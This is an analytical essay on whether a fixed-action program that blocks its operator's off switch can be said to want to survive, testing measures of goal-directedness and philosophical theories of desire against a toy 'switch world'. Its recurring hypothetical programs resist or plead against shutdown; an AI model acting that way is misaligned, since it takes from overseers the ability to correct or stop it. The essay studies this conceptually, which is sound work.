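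The observer concludes that the program is probably an agent that wants the balloon. Watching for longer makes this worse, as the probability rises to about 0.998 after 100 steps down a longer corridor. But if the program's code stays the same and someone moves the fourth balloon behind it as well, M_agent for ten steps falls to about 1 in 650,000, and the observer gives a probability of more than 0.999 that the program is a device.

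The device explanation does badly here because simple devices get no extra weight. "Always go right" starts out no more likely than a complicated mixture of all four directions. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version of the test that favours short programs, in which a device whose shortest description is ℓ bits long has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. Suppose that "always right" takes 3 bits. Its weight is then 1/8, and since it predicts every step perfectly, M_device is at least 1/8 however long the run lasts. After ten steps, the probability that the program is an agent drops from 0.87 to 0.15 or less. Any description shorter than about 5.5 bits would also reverse the verdict at that point.

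Longer descriptions delay the reversal but don't prevent it. After T steps, M_agent is about 1/(4(T + 1)), and it keeps shrinking because each further step without a mistake is evidence against all the agents that sometimes make mistakes. Even if "always right" took 20 bits, the device would be ahead after about 262,000 steps.

An advocate of the agent explanation could object that the comparison is now unfair, and add an agent that never makes mistakes, with a fixed weight of its own. Both explanations would then predict every step perfectly, so further observation would not favour either. The result would depend on whether "go right" or "reach the balloon" has the shorter description, and for phrases this short, that could depend on the choice of programming language.

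Orseau and colleagues also point out that a device's program can contain a general procedure for pursuing goals, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed amount of code. They suggest reducing this problem by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two labels with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy.

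The calculation starts from a candidate utility function. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the behaviour except how successful it is. These policies range from one that always makes the best choice, through blind guessing, to one that always makes the worst. MEG uses whichever of them predicts the actual policy π best, and compares its predictions with blind guessing:

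MEG(π) = max over p of the average of Σ [log p(action | input) − log(1/n)]

Here p is one of the most-random policies, n is the number of available actions, and the sum is over all the decisions. The average is over the situations that arise under π. For a single decision between two actions, the score ranges from 0 to log 2, which is about 0.69. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

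MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 for getting cheese. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

Now suppose that the mouse always goes left. This takes it to the cheese half the time, so knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict its moves, and it scores 0 for getting cheese. But it scores the full 0.69 for being on the left, because an observer who assumes that it wants to be there will predict every move. A fixed-action program can therefore be as goal-directed as possible if the observer picks a suitable goal.

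A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for getting cheese. MEG measures how unlikely a policy's result is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity.

### The switch world scores

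The same calculation applies to one step of the switch world. The program detects whether the operator is reaching and then blocks or waits. The candidate goal is to be running at the end of the step.

An observer who supposes that always-block wants to run can only guess its action when the operator's hand is away, because both actions leave the program running. When the operator reaches, the observer predicts "block" with certainty, because only blocking leaves it running. The average over the two cases is half of 0.69, or 0.35.

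The table also includes a program that blocks only when the operator reaches for the switch, a program that tosses a coin, and a second goal of having the switch jammed.

| Program | Score for running | Score for a jammed switch |
|---|---|---|
| Always-block | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Always-wait | 0.35, by minimising it | 0.69, by minimising it |
| Blocks only when the operator reaches | 0.35 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

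The first three programs all score 0.35 for running, as does every program that gives a definite response to each input, including one that blocks only when the operator's hand is away. If programs that do worse than chance got a negative score, always-wait would score −0.35, but always-block would still tie with the program that responds to the operator.

The two programs do differ in their scores for the goal of a jammed switch. If someone has to credit always-block with a goal, the evidence for a jammed switch is twice as strong as the evidence for survival. For the program that responds to the operator, survival is the better explanation, and the goal of a jammed switch explains none of its behaviour. This fits most people's impression that the second program is the one that seems to care about being switched off.

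MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence that some variables provide about a policy's goals, so a score of 0.35 doesn't mean that always-block wants to survive about half as much as it could. Easy goals provide less evidence. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, and 21.4 when two did. In the switch world, survival is an easy goal half the time, when the operator isn't reaching.

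Larger problems also provide more evidence. Over ten steps, always-block scores about 3.5 for running. Always-wait scores only about 0.69, because the operator switches it off after two steps on average, and the actions it would have returned after that don't affect the score.

The score also depends on what the observer counts as an input, even when the programs' behaviour stays the same. Suppose the model leaves the operator's movements out of the decision because always-block ignores them. At every step, blocking is then better for survival than waiting, and always-block scores 0.69 for running instead of 0.35. Always-wait also scores 0.69, because it minimises running.

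### Goals about the program's own output

Jamming the switch is almost the same thing as returning "block". MacDermott and colleagues warn that this kind of goal can make the measure trivial. If the utility function can refer to a system's own actions, one can be written to fit any policy, so every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score. Always-plead, for example, would get that score for the goal of printing "Please do not switch me off". They note that it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

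Their own remedy is to consider only goals about things other than the system's actions, such as whether the program is running. But an observer who leaves out the variable a system is pursuing will get a misleadingly low score.

Another remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to weight each utility function by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This works well against the twitching robot, whose utility function has to list a long series of random movements, but not against a fixed-action program. "Score 1 for every 'block'" is about as short as a utility function can be, so the penalty favours it over a function that rewards survival, which has to define what it means for the machine to be running.

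Xu and Rivera propose a measure of goal-directedness that compares two ways of getting a policy. One is to draw rewards at random and find the best policy for them, and the other is to draw a policy at random. By this measure, a policy is goal-directed if the first way is much more likely to produce it.

A building with three rooms shows what this implies for constant policies. At each step a program chooses which room to be in next, and each room has a random reward. The program has three choices in each of three rooms, so there are 27 possible policies. The best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward from wherever the program is, so "go to room 3" is best one time in three and scores 1/3 divided by 1/27, which is 9. "Stay where you are" is best only if all three rooms have exactly the same reward, which practically never happens, so it scores 0.

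Either of these can be a fixed-action program. If the available outputs are room numbers, a program that always returns "3" scores 9. If the outputs are "stay", "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", a program that always returns "stay" scores 0. The score depends on what the output does in the building, so a constant output doesn't by itself raise or lower it.

Xu and Rivera also prefer sparse rewards, which occur in only a few situations, as a rough substitute for simplicity. In experiments on thousands of small random environments, policies that scored as more goal-directed under their method tended to stay put less and move through more of the environment.

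### The cheese-craving stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG with a series of odd cases. In one, they replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it does as well at getting cheese as anything in its position could. Its behaviour would be the same whether it acted at random or pursued the cheese as well as possible, so a measure based on optimal behaviour might seem unable to rule out that the stone wants cheese.

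MacDermott and colleagues can reply with their proof that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. If every policy gets the same result, the most random policy is blind guessing, so assuming the goal predicts behaviour no better than blind guessing does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may already deal with the case of the stone. They add, about a similar case with no cheese, that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because no behaviour can be evidence of wanting the cheese when nothing the system does can affect it.

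In the switch world, always-plead is in the stone's position. Whatever it prints, the operator reaches at random, so it scores 0 for running.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more broadly that nobody can say exactly which goal a score is about. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any cheese, may want it now or later, and may want to eat it or only to have it. The two conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. Always-block supports their conclusion, since its score for running doubles when the observer leaves out an input the program never uses.

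Other differences in score come from the world rather than the observer. If always-plead had run on the robot that asked students not to switch it off, and its only alternative had been to say nothing, pleading would have been the better way to stay on, because the plea made students more likely to leave the robot on. Always-plead would then have scored 0.69 for running, the highest possible score, although the same line of code scores 0 in the switch world.

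## The view that wanting requires responding to consequences

MEG could not distinguish always-block from a program that watches the operator, because it scores what a program does in the world as it is. Other theories are based on what a program would do if its actions had different effects. Someone who closes a window to keep the rain out would leave it open if closing it let the rain in. On this view, always-block wants to keep running only if it blocks because blocking keeps it running, and would stop blocking if blocking no longer had that effect.

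### Purpose as correction by feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. This idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

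Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal. They admit that this is vague and use negative feedback to make it more precise. In negative feedback, signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A healthy person lifting a glass of water to her mouth corrects the movement as she goes. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that steers towards a moving light can fail in the same way if it overcorrects each time it overshoots.

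Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the claim that all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed at any final condition. A gun can serve the shooter's purpose, but the shooter can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target guide its course, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

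Always-block is more like the clock. Its output is orderly and may serve somebody's purpose, but no signal from the operator or the switch ever changes it. Rosenblueth and colleagues allow for purposeful acts without feedback along the way. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is too fast for anything the snake sees to alter it. But they hold that signals from the goal are necessary at some time, and the snake has to detect the frog before it strikes. Always-block never uses such signals.

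A thermostat meets this standard much better than a program that always returns the same action, and so does a program that blocks the operator only when the operator reaches for the off switch. But feedback corrects errors only while the system's output has its usual effect on the world.

### The robot behind the lens

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* shows what can happen when that connection breaks. The robot fires its laser at whatever looks blue. If someone fits its camera with a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the robot starts shooting yellow things. It doesn't try to prevent the change or correct for it, because its program contains nothing about lenses.

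In another test, a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it fires at the hologram, without effect, and ignores the projector. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. The essay then gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the original code still controls the laser. Knowledge about consequences makes no difference unless it can affect what the system does. Always-block would likewise go on returning "block" even if it received a complete wiring diagram as input.

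The essay concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". In a comment below it, Wei Dai describes a robot that makes this distinction harder to apply. This robot represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, assigns negative utility to blue ones, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. It would also keep firing at the hologram, because no failure could change its prediction. It chooses each shot for its predicted result, but it responds to actual results no better than the original robot. Someone who thinks wanting is an inner state may classify the two robots differently, but a test of how they respond to real consequences would not distinguish them.

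### Mice, cheese and a rock in a pipe

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalise the idea by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently (counterfactual adaptation). A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

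A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it is not an agent, and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise the test for agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues proposed. Because the test is based only on what a system actually does, it can classify a system as an agent when its behaviour fits a goal by accident. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, a goal cannot shorten the description of its behaviour. This applies to Always-block, which has only two possible outputs.

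Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

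P(cheese | chooses right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should choose right. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
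|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

When the ice is very slippery and the cheese is probably on the right, the mouse should choose left and expect to slip to the right. A mouse that adapts makes the better choice in all four cases, while one that always chooses right does so in only two. An experimenter who tried only those two cases could not tell the mice apart.

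The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse in the grid many times so it can learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter moves the cheese in every round, the mouse can learn to go left. If she moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse will go right and probably miss it. This failure is not evidence of what the mouse wants, because the mouse had no way of knowing about the change.

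Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that wanted only cheese would stop adapting to changes in the ice, because its position would no longer affect whether it got any. If the mouse's choice had no effect on anything, it should stop adapting to the cheese's location too. If it kept adapting, its behaviour would depend on where the cheese was, but it would not be acting to get cheese.

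### Rewiring the switch world

We can run the same experiment in the switch world by changing what the outputs do. If the machine is rewired so that "block" cuts the power and "wait" works as before, always-block shuts off at the first step. A program that had been blocking in order to keep running, and could find out about the rewiring, would start waiting, because waiting gives it an even chance of staying on at each step.

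A single rewiring can mislead, so a second one helps. In it, the two outputs swap roles, so "wait" jams the switch and "block" leaves it alone. The table compares always-block and always-wait with two other programs. One blocks only when the operator reaches for the switch, and the other keeps records across many runs, tries both outputs, and settles on the one that has kept it running longer. The entries for this last program describe what happens after it has settled.

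| Program | Original wiring | "Block" cuts the power | Outputs swapped | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-block | Never switched off | Off at step 1 | Off at step 2 on average | No |
| Always-wait | Off at step 2 on average | Off at step 2 on average | Never switched off | No |
| Blocks only when the operator reaches | Never switched off | Off at step 2 on average | Off at step 2 on average | No |
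| Keeps records | Never switched off | Off at step 2 on average | Never switched off | Yes |

With the original wiring, the program that keeps records settles on "block" and then behaves exactly like always-block. After that, the two behave differently only if someone changes the wiring and gives the record-keeping program enough runs to learn about the change.

A program that blocks only when the operator reaches looks more purposeful than one that always blocks. When "block" cuts the power, it also lasts as long as any program could, but only by luck. Once the operator reaches, both outputs lead to the machine being off, so its mistake makes no difference. If the outputs are swapped, the mistake matters, because the program returns "block" just when "wait" would have saved it. It responds to what the operator does, but not to what its own outputs do. The program that always waits happens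 to fit its surroundings when the outputs are swapped, as the rock fits the pipe, and it can then never be switched off.

An experimenter who cannot see a program's code can't rule out that it would adapt to some rewiring she hasn't tried. Reading the code of always-block settles the question, because its output doesn't depend on the wiring. If no part of a system adapts to changes elsewhere, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents identifies none and returns an ordinary chain of causes. For always-block, the chain runs from the code to the output to the switch.

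This approach also avoids the problem of goals about a program's own output. Kenton and colleagues look for goals among the effects of an action, which an experimenter can change. An experimenter cannot change the fact that a program that outputs "block" has output "block", so no experiment of this kind could provide evidence that the program has the goal of outputting it.

MacDermott and colleagues, who proposed MEG, suggest that changing a system's situation might separate true goals from spurious ones, though they left this to future work. A true goal should still predict the system's behaviour after the change. By that standard, survival is a spurious goal for always-block. It correctly predicts that the program will block when the operator reaches, but only with the original wiring.

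### Whether the programmer's purpose counts

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the alteration. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt as a combined system, which counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

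The same reasoning applies to always-block. Suppose a programmer wrote "block" to keep the machine running, and would have written "wait" if she had known that "block" would cut the power. She and the program together pass the test. If she instead picked "block" by tossing a coin, the code is the same, but the wiring would not have affected her choice, so the pair fails. The pair also fails if the machine is rewired after she retires, because nobody would then rewrite the code.

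The programmer's purpose explains why the program returns "block" and not "wait", which the code alone cannot explain. But it doesn't follow that the program has that purpose. A carpenter using a hammer can adapt to harder wood without the hammer wanting to drive nails. Similarly, if the programmer had wedged a brick under the switch for the same reason, the brick would not have had her purpose.

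Several of the writers discussed here distinguish a machine's goals from those of its makers. Rosenblueth and colleagues do so for the clock. The essay about the blue-shooting robot says that reducing blue may have been a goal of the government department that commissioned the robot, and that attributing this goal to the robot itself confuses two levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same distinction in *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They write that the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted scientific fame and promotion within IBM, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves, and that it would be a mistake to think Deep Blue wanted its engineers to become famous.

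Programmers often want a machine to stay on only for some further purpose, such as finishing the payroll. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their procedure depends on which variables the model includes. The procedure labels the immediate effects of an omitted decision as decisions, and the immediate causes of an omitted goal as goals. If a model left out both the programmer and the payroll, it would therefore show a program that decides to block and has running as its goal, and the program would appear to have a survival drive only because those variables were missing.

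Some combinations of systems may nevertheless form a single agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a group of simpler agents counts as one collective agent, with goals that may differ from those of its members. They look for joint actions that make sense as rational and goal-directed. A programmer and always-block are not a group of this kind, because only the programmer is an agent. Origins also matter in theories that base desire on biological function, but those theories concern the origins of a thing's inner states, and always-block has no evident states of that sort.

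### Frozen networks that can read

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They say the trained policy is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen. For example, a network trained to keep itself running in the original switch world might learn to block whenever the operator reached for the switch. If someone then rewired the machine, the network would keep blocking until somebody retrained it.

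This seems too strict for networks that can take in new information without changing their weights. A language model might read that "block" now cuts the power and answer "wait" instead. Its policy arguably hasn't changed, because the weights already determined how it would answer that text, but the same could be said of a person if her brain determines how she will respond to news. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents, and note that it is easy to tell a person in words that the consequences of her actions have changed. It would be arbitrary not to give the same chance to a model that can read. Their claim about trained policies is only meant to hold in general, so it allows this exception.

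It is easy to pass the test in this way, however. Here is a program that does it in three lines:

```
input: a note about the wiring
if the note says "block cuts the power", return "wait"
otherwise, return "block"
```

This program adapts to one rewiring but fails if the outputs are swapped, because its only rule about notes doesn't cover that case. A yes-or-no test of whether a system ever adapts would put this program in the same class as a human being. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the 2022 definition for making only a binary distinction. They also object that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events, such as the mouse's move, and which describe the rules behind them, such as the mouse's policy.

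MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree in a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*. They distinguish how quickly a system adapts, how well it adapts, how many changes in its environment it can adapt to, and how many changes in its goal. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. The post puts language models at the highest of four levels that Dennett distinguished, that of systems that learn from others, because they learn from human writing during training and people can teach them some things in a prompt.

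A system's worst-case regret, the most it falls short of the best available policy, is one measure of how well it adapts. In the switch world, this can be the shortfall in its chance of surviving a step. Worst-case regret over the three wirings is 1/2 for always-block, always-wait and the program that blocks only when the operator reaches. It is also 1/2 for the three-line program, even with accurate notes, because that program falls short when the outputs are swapped. The program that keeps records has a regret of 0 once it has settled.

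In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt describe an AI agent by a subjective causal model, which gives the policy the agent would choose in different scenarios, including ones where the environment has shifted. Such a description could be very long for a language model, but for always-block it would give the same policy in every scenario.

Another objection is that people can want things without being able to act on them, like the sailor adrift without a radio. A defender of the test can reply that the sailor would behave differently if her actions had different consequences. For example, she would call for help if she found a working radio. A completely paralysed person is a harder case because she has no behaviour to change, so failing to adapt is not always evidence that a system wants nothing. *Agency from a causal perspective* sets such cases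 aside by using "agent" only for systems that act. Always-block, though, could have had a different output, and it fails to adapt even when changing that output would save it.

### "Wantlike" behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares use a weaker standard, which they call "wantlike" behaviour: steering robustly towards a particular result. A rock that rolls downhill doesn't qualify, but it would start to if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way to the bottom. A thermostat qualifies in a very simple way because it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in a fairly wide range of conditions. It can do this with two strips of metal that bend as they warm and trip a switch.

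Yudkowsky and Soares say that the thermostat doesn't predict the results of its actions, search for better ones or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heating indefinitely. This kind of failure disqualifies it under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but for Yudkowsky and Soares it shows only that the thermostat is at the bottom of a long scale.

On this view, a digger wasp comes closer to wanting something than a program that returns a fixed action does. Before dragging a dead cricket into her burrow, the wasp leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket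 straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this wasp behaved as though she could learn that her policy had failed, but they allow that she may only have been following a slightly more flexible set of rules.

They argue that evolution keeps producing wantlike behaviour because it overcomes a wider range of obstacles. A driver who has memorised a series of turns gets lost when the route changes, while one who has learned the street map can plan a new one. The stages in between are also useful, so a system can gradually become more wantlike.

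On this scale, the program that blocks only when the operator reaches to turn it off is close to the thermostat, since it counters a disturbance when one occurs. Always-block is closer to the rock because, although it stays on whatever the operator does, its action never changes.

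## The view that desire and intention are inner states

The tests described so far classify a system by what it does, or by what it would do in other circumstances. Many philosophers think behaviour is only evidence of a desire, which they take to be a state inside an agent that helps produce its behaviour. Two systems could therefore always behave the same way and still have different desires. On this view, whether always-block wants to keep running depends on the processing between its input and its output, and it does very little processing.

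### What makes a state a desire

The most widely held theory of desire explains it in terms of action. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting" is trying to get, but a person can crave a mango without trying to get one, perhaps because she has none at home and doesn't feel like going out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith clearly states the version in which wanting something means being disposed to do what one believes is likely to get it. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to go to the fridge if she thinks there is one in it, and to the shop if she thinks there isn't, and she can have this disposition even while she stays on the sofa.

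To want to run in this sense, always-block would need a belief that blocking keeps it running, and that belief would have to affect its output. The belief and the desire would also have to be separable, so the whole program could not count as both. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) gives an example that he credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one if she knows what it is, but generally not if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease and the offer is a joke. Her desire is the same in both cases, but her belief changes what she does. No change of belief could alter what always-block does, so nothing distinguishes a belief in it from a desire.

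Critics think Smith's theory is both too generous and too strict. Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and who becomes disposed to serve in just that way. The theory implies that he wants to double fault, but he doesn't. The theory also seems to exclude some real desires. A person can want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, or want never to have been born, and no action of hers would help. Defenders can reply that these are wishes rather than desires. Neither objection supports attributing desires to always-block, because the tennis case shows the theory attributing too many desires, and the woman waiting for the committee has other signs of wanting, such as her feelings about the result.

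On Galen Strawson's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. He argues that a creature could have these feelings, and therefore desires, without being disposed to act. Some people with brain injuries may be like this. By contrast, Always-block acts, but its code contains nothing that could count as a feeling. Carolyn Morillo draws on neuroscience to defend a similar theory. She identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Because this release also helps to cause action, she concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure. Opponents reply that people usually feel pleasure because they got what they wanted, and that a cause must be distinct from its effect.

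A third group of theories connects desire with goodness. Socrates may have thought that wanting something is believing it to be good. David Lewis argued that one version of this idea leads to contradictions in decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their desires in different ways. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good, much as a face in a crowd may appear to be Mikhail Gorbachev's. A person can believe that exercise is good without its appearing good to her. Rats are a problem for this theory because they seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. The theory gives even less support to the idea that Always-block has desires. Its code never uses the report of what the operator is doing, so the operator's hand can't appear good or bad to it.

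Timothy Schroeder, building on work by Fred Dretske, agrees with Morillo that the reward system is the common cause of desire's effects, but he thinks its output is a kind of unconscious learning and pleasure is only one of the things it causes. In support, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A creature that could neither move nor feel might therefore have desires, which strikes many people as outlandish. Always-block doesn't learn, so it has no desires on this theory. The program that records its runs and settles on whichever output has kept it running longer comes much closer to having one. If its records count as representations of running, then on this theory it desires to run, at least until it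 stops learning.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define desires by their biological function, which is to produce actions. A desire that fails to produce any action still has this function, just as a heart too weak to pump enough blood still has the function of pumping it. The tennis player whose belief about double faults leads to double faults isn't a counterexample, because producing them isn't the belief's function.

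This theory gives the strongest support for saying that always-block has a desire. Suppose engineers start a thousand programs, half of which always block and half of which always wait, and after ten steps copy only those that are still running. Almost all the copies will block. The instruction to return "block" could then reasonably be said to have the function of keeping the program running, because earlier copies of the instruction survived by doing so. But something can have a function without having desires, as a heart does. Millikan and Papineau are describing mental states, which work together with other states to guide behaviour, whereas the instruction in always-block produces the output without interacting with anything else. An instruction that a programmer typed yesterday also lacks the history of selection that would give it a function.

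### Preferences without desires

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that an agent can have preferences without desires. He treats a desire as a state of the whole agent, often conscious, which combines with beliefs to make sense of an intentional action. A preference, in his account, is sub-personal, a state of the machinery inside the agent. It represents the expected value of a situation, an action, or a particular action in a particular situation. An animal needn't be aware of its preferences or reason with them, and Spurrett thinks some insects plausibly have them.

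He separates this idea from revealed preference theory. An agent whose behaviour consistently maximises something doesn't have preferences in his sense unless it also produces and uses representations of value. Economists who say always-block prefers blocking because it always blocks are therefore using "prefers" in a different sense.

Spurrett's explanation of why animals would evolve preferences also explains why always-block doesn't need them. An animal's actions use resources such as energy, water and time, expose it to danger, and bring returns such as food, rest and mates, all in varying amounts. When an animal sees a watering hole and a predator nearby, it has to balance its thirst against the risk, and representing both on one scale is a good way to do so. In the switch world, there are only two outputs, neither uses resources or adds danger, and blocking is never worse for survival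 than waiting. Storing values for the outputs would add machinery without changing what the program does. If blocking drained a battery that recharged only while the program waited, the program would have two needs to balance, and preferences might become useful.

Suppose a programmer stores in always-block the chance of still running at the end of a step for each output, 1 for "block" and 0.5 for "wait", and makes it return the output with the higher number. The program still returns "block" every time, but it now ranks its options first. Whether the ranking is a preference in Spurrett's sense depends on whether the numbers represent anything. Labelling them "values" isn't enough, and the programmer might have typed them at random. The case for a preference is stronger in the program that keeps records, because its numbers come from how long it ran and change when that changes. Spurrett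 relies on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation without defending it. Even if the stored numbers represent values, always-block would have a preference but no desire.

### Different programs with the same output

The following program takes no input:

```
for each output, "block" and "wait":
    calculate the chance of still running after ten steps
return the output with the higher chance
```

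This program works from a description of the switch world that the programmer stored in it. It calculates 1 for "block" and 1/1,024 for "wait", so it returns "block". Even if it spent an hour simulating a billion runs first, its output would be the same every time. By the definition used so far, it is a fixed-action program, like always-block.

The online post *Controlling Constant Programs* discusses programs of this kind, which take no input and so have an output fixed by their code alone. Its main example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains 1,000. The closed box contains 1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In one version of the model, separate programs compute the player's choice and the prediction. They always return the same answer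 but can differ in every other way. For example, the predictor might use a short rule while the player works through a long proof. The prize depends only on what the programs return, so it contains no information about how either one computed its answer.

The post also explains how a program can decide something when its code already determines the answer. The player doesn't have its output in advance. It looks for proofs about what it would win by taking one box or both, and once it has proved that one box wins 1,000,000 and both win 1,000, it takes one. Its code determines this result by comparing the two options, which gives one reasonable meaning to the claim that a machine chooses. Always-block's code also determines its output, but it does so without comparing options.

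A complication in this method shows how little "could have waited" means for always-block. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the player could prove beforehand that it would never take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both would win any sum, and its comparison would be useless. The method works because the player normally can't prove what it will do before it decides. But it is easy to prove that always-block never returns "wait", so it is true that if always-block returns "wait", the operator goes home, and also true that if it returns "wait", he doesn't. To find out what would happen if it waited, an observer has to imagine a program with different code.

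Theories of desire can distinguish the deliberating program from always-block even though both always return "block". The deliberating program's stored description works rather like a belief. If the programmer corrected it to state that "block" cuts the power, the remaining code would return "wait". The code that selects the higher chance of running works rather like a desire, and it stays the same when the description changes. But if someone rewires the machine without updating the description, the program still returns "block". It therefore fails a test of counterfactual adaptation, though perhaps only because its description is out of date.

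The table applies each theory to the deliberating program and to the program that keeps records.

| Theory of desire | Deliberates from a stored description | Keeps records of its runs |
|---|---|---|
| Action guided by belief | Arguably wants to run | Arguably wants to run |
| Pleasure | No sign of a want | No sign of a want |
| Apparent good | Only if a high score counts as appearing good | Only if a high score counts as appearing good |
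| Reward-based learning | No want, because it does not learn | Wants to run while it is learning, if its records represent running |
| Biological function | Depends on the history of its code | Depends on the history of its code |

Adding deliberation to a program would therefore not satisfy everyone who thinks desires are inner states. It matters most to followers of Smith and hardly at all to followers of Strawson.

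### Block's lookup table

Block's paper contains the best-known argument that inner processing matters. The argument is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason. Block challenges the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types by describing a machine that can do this but has no intelligence.

The machine takes part in typed conversations that last up to an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, so a large team could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences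 so far, and so on. It will reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

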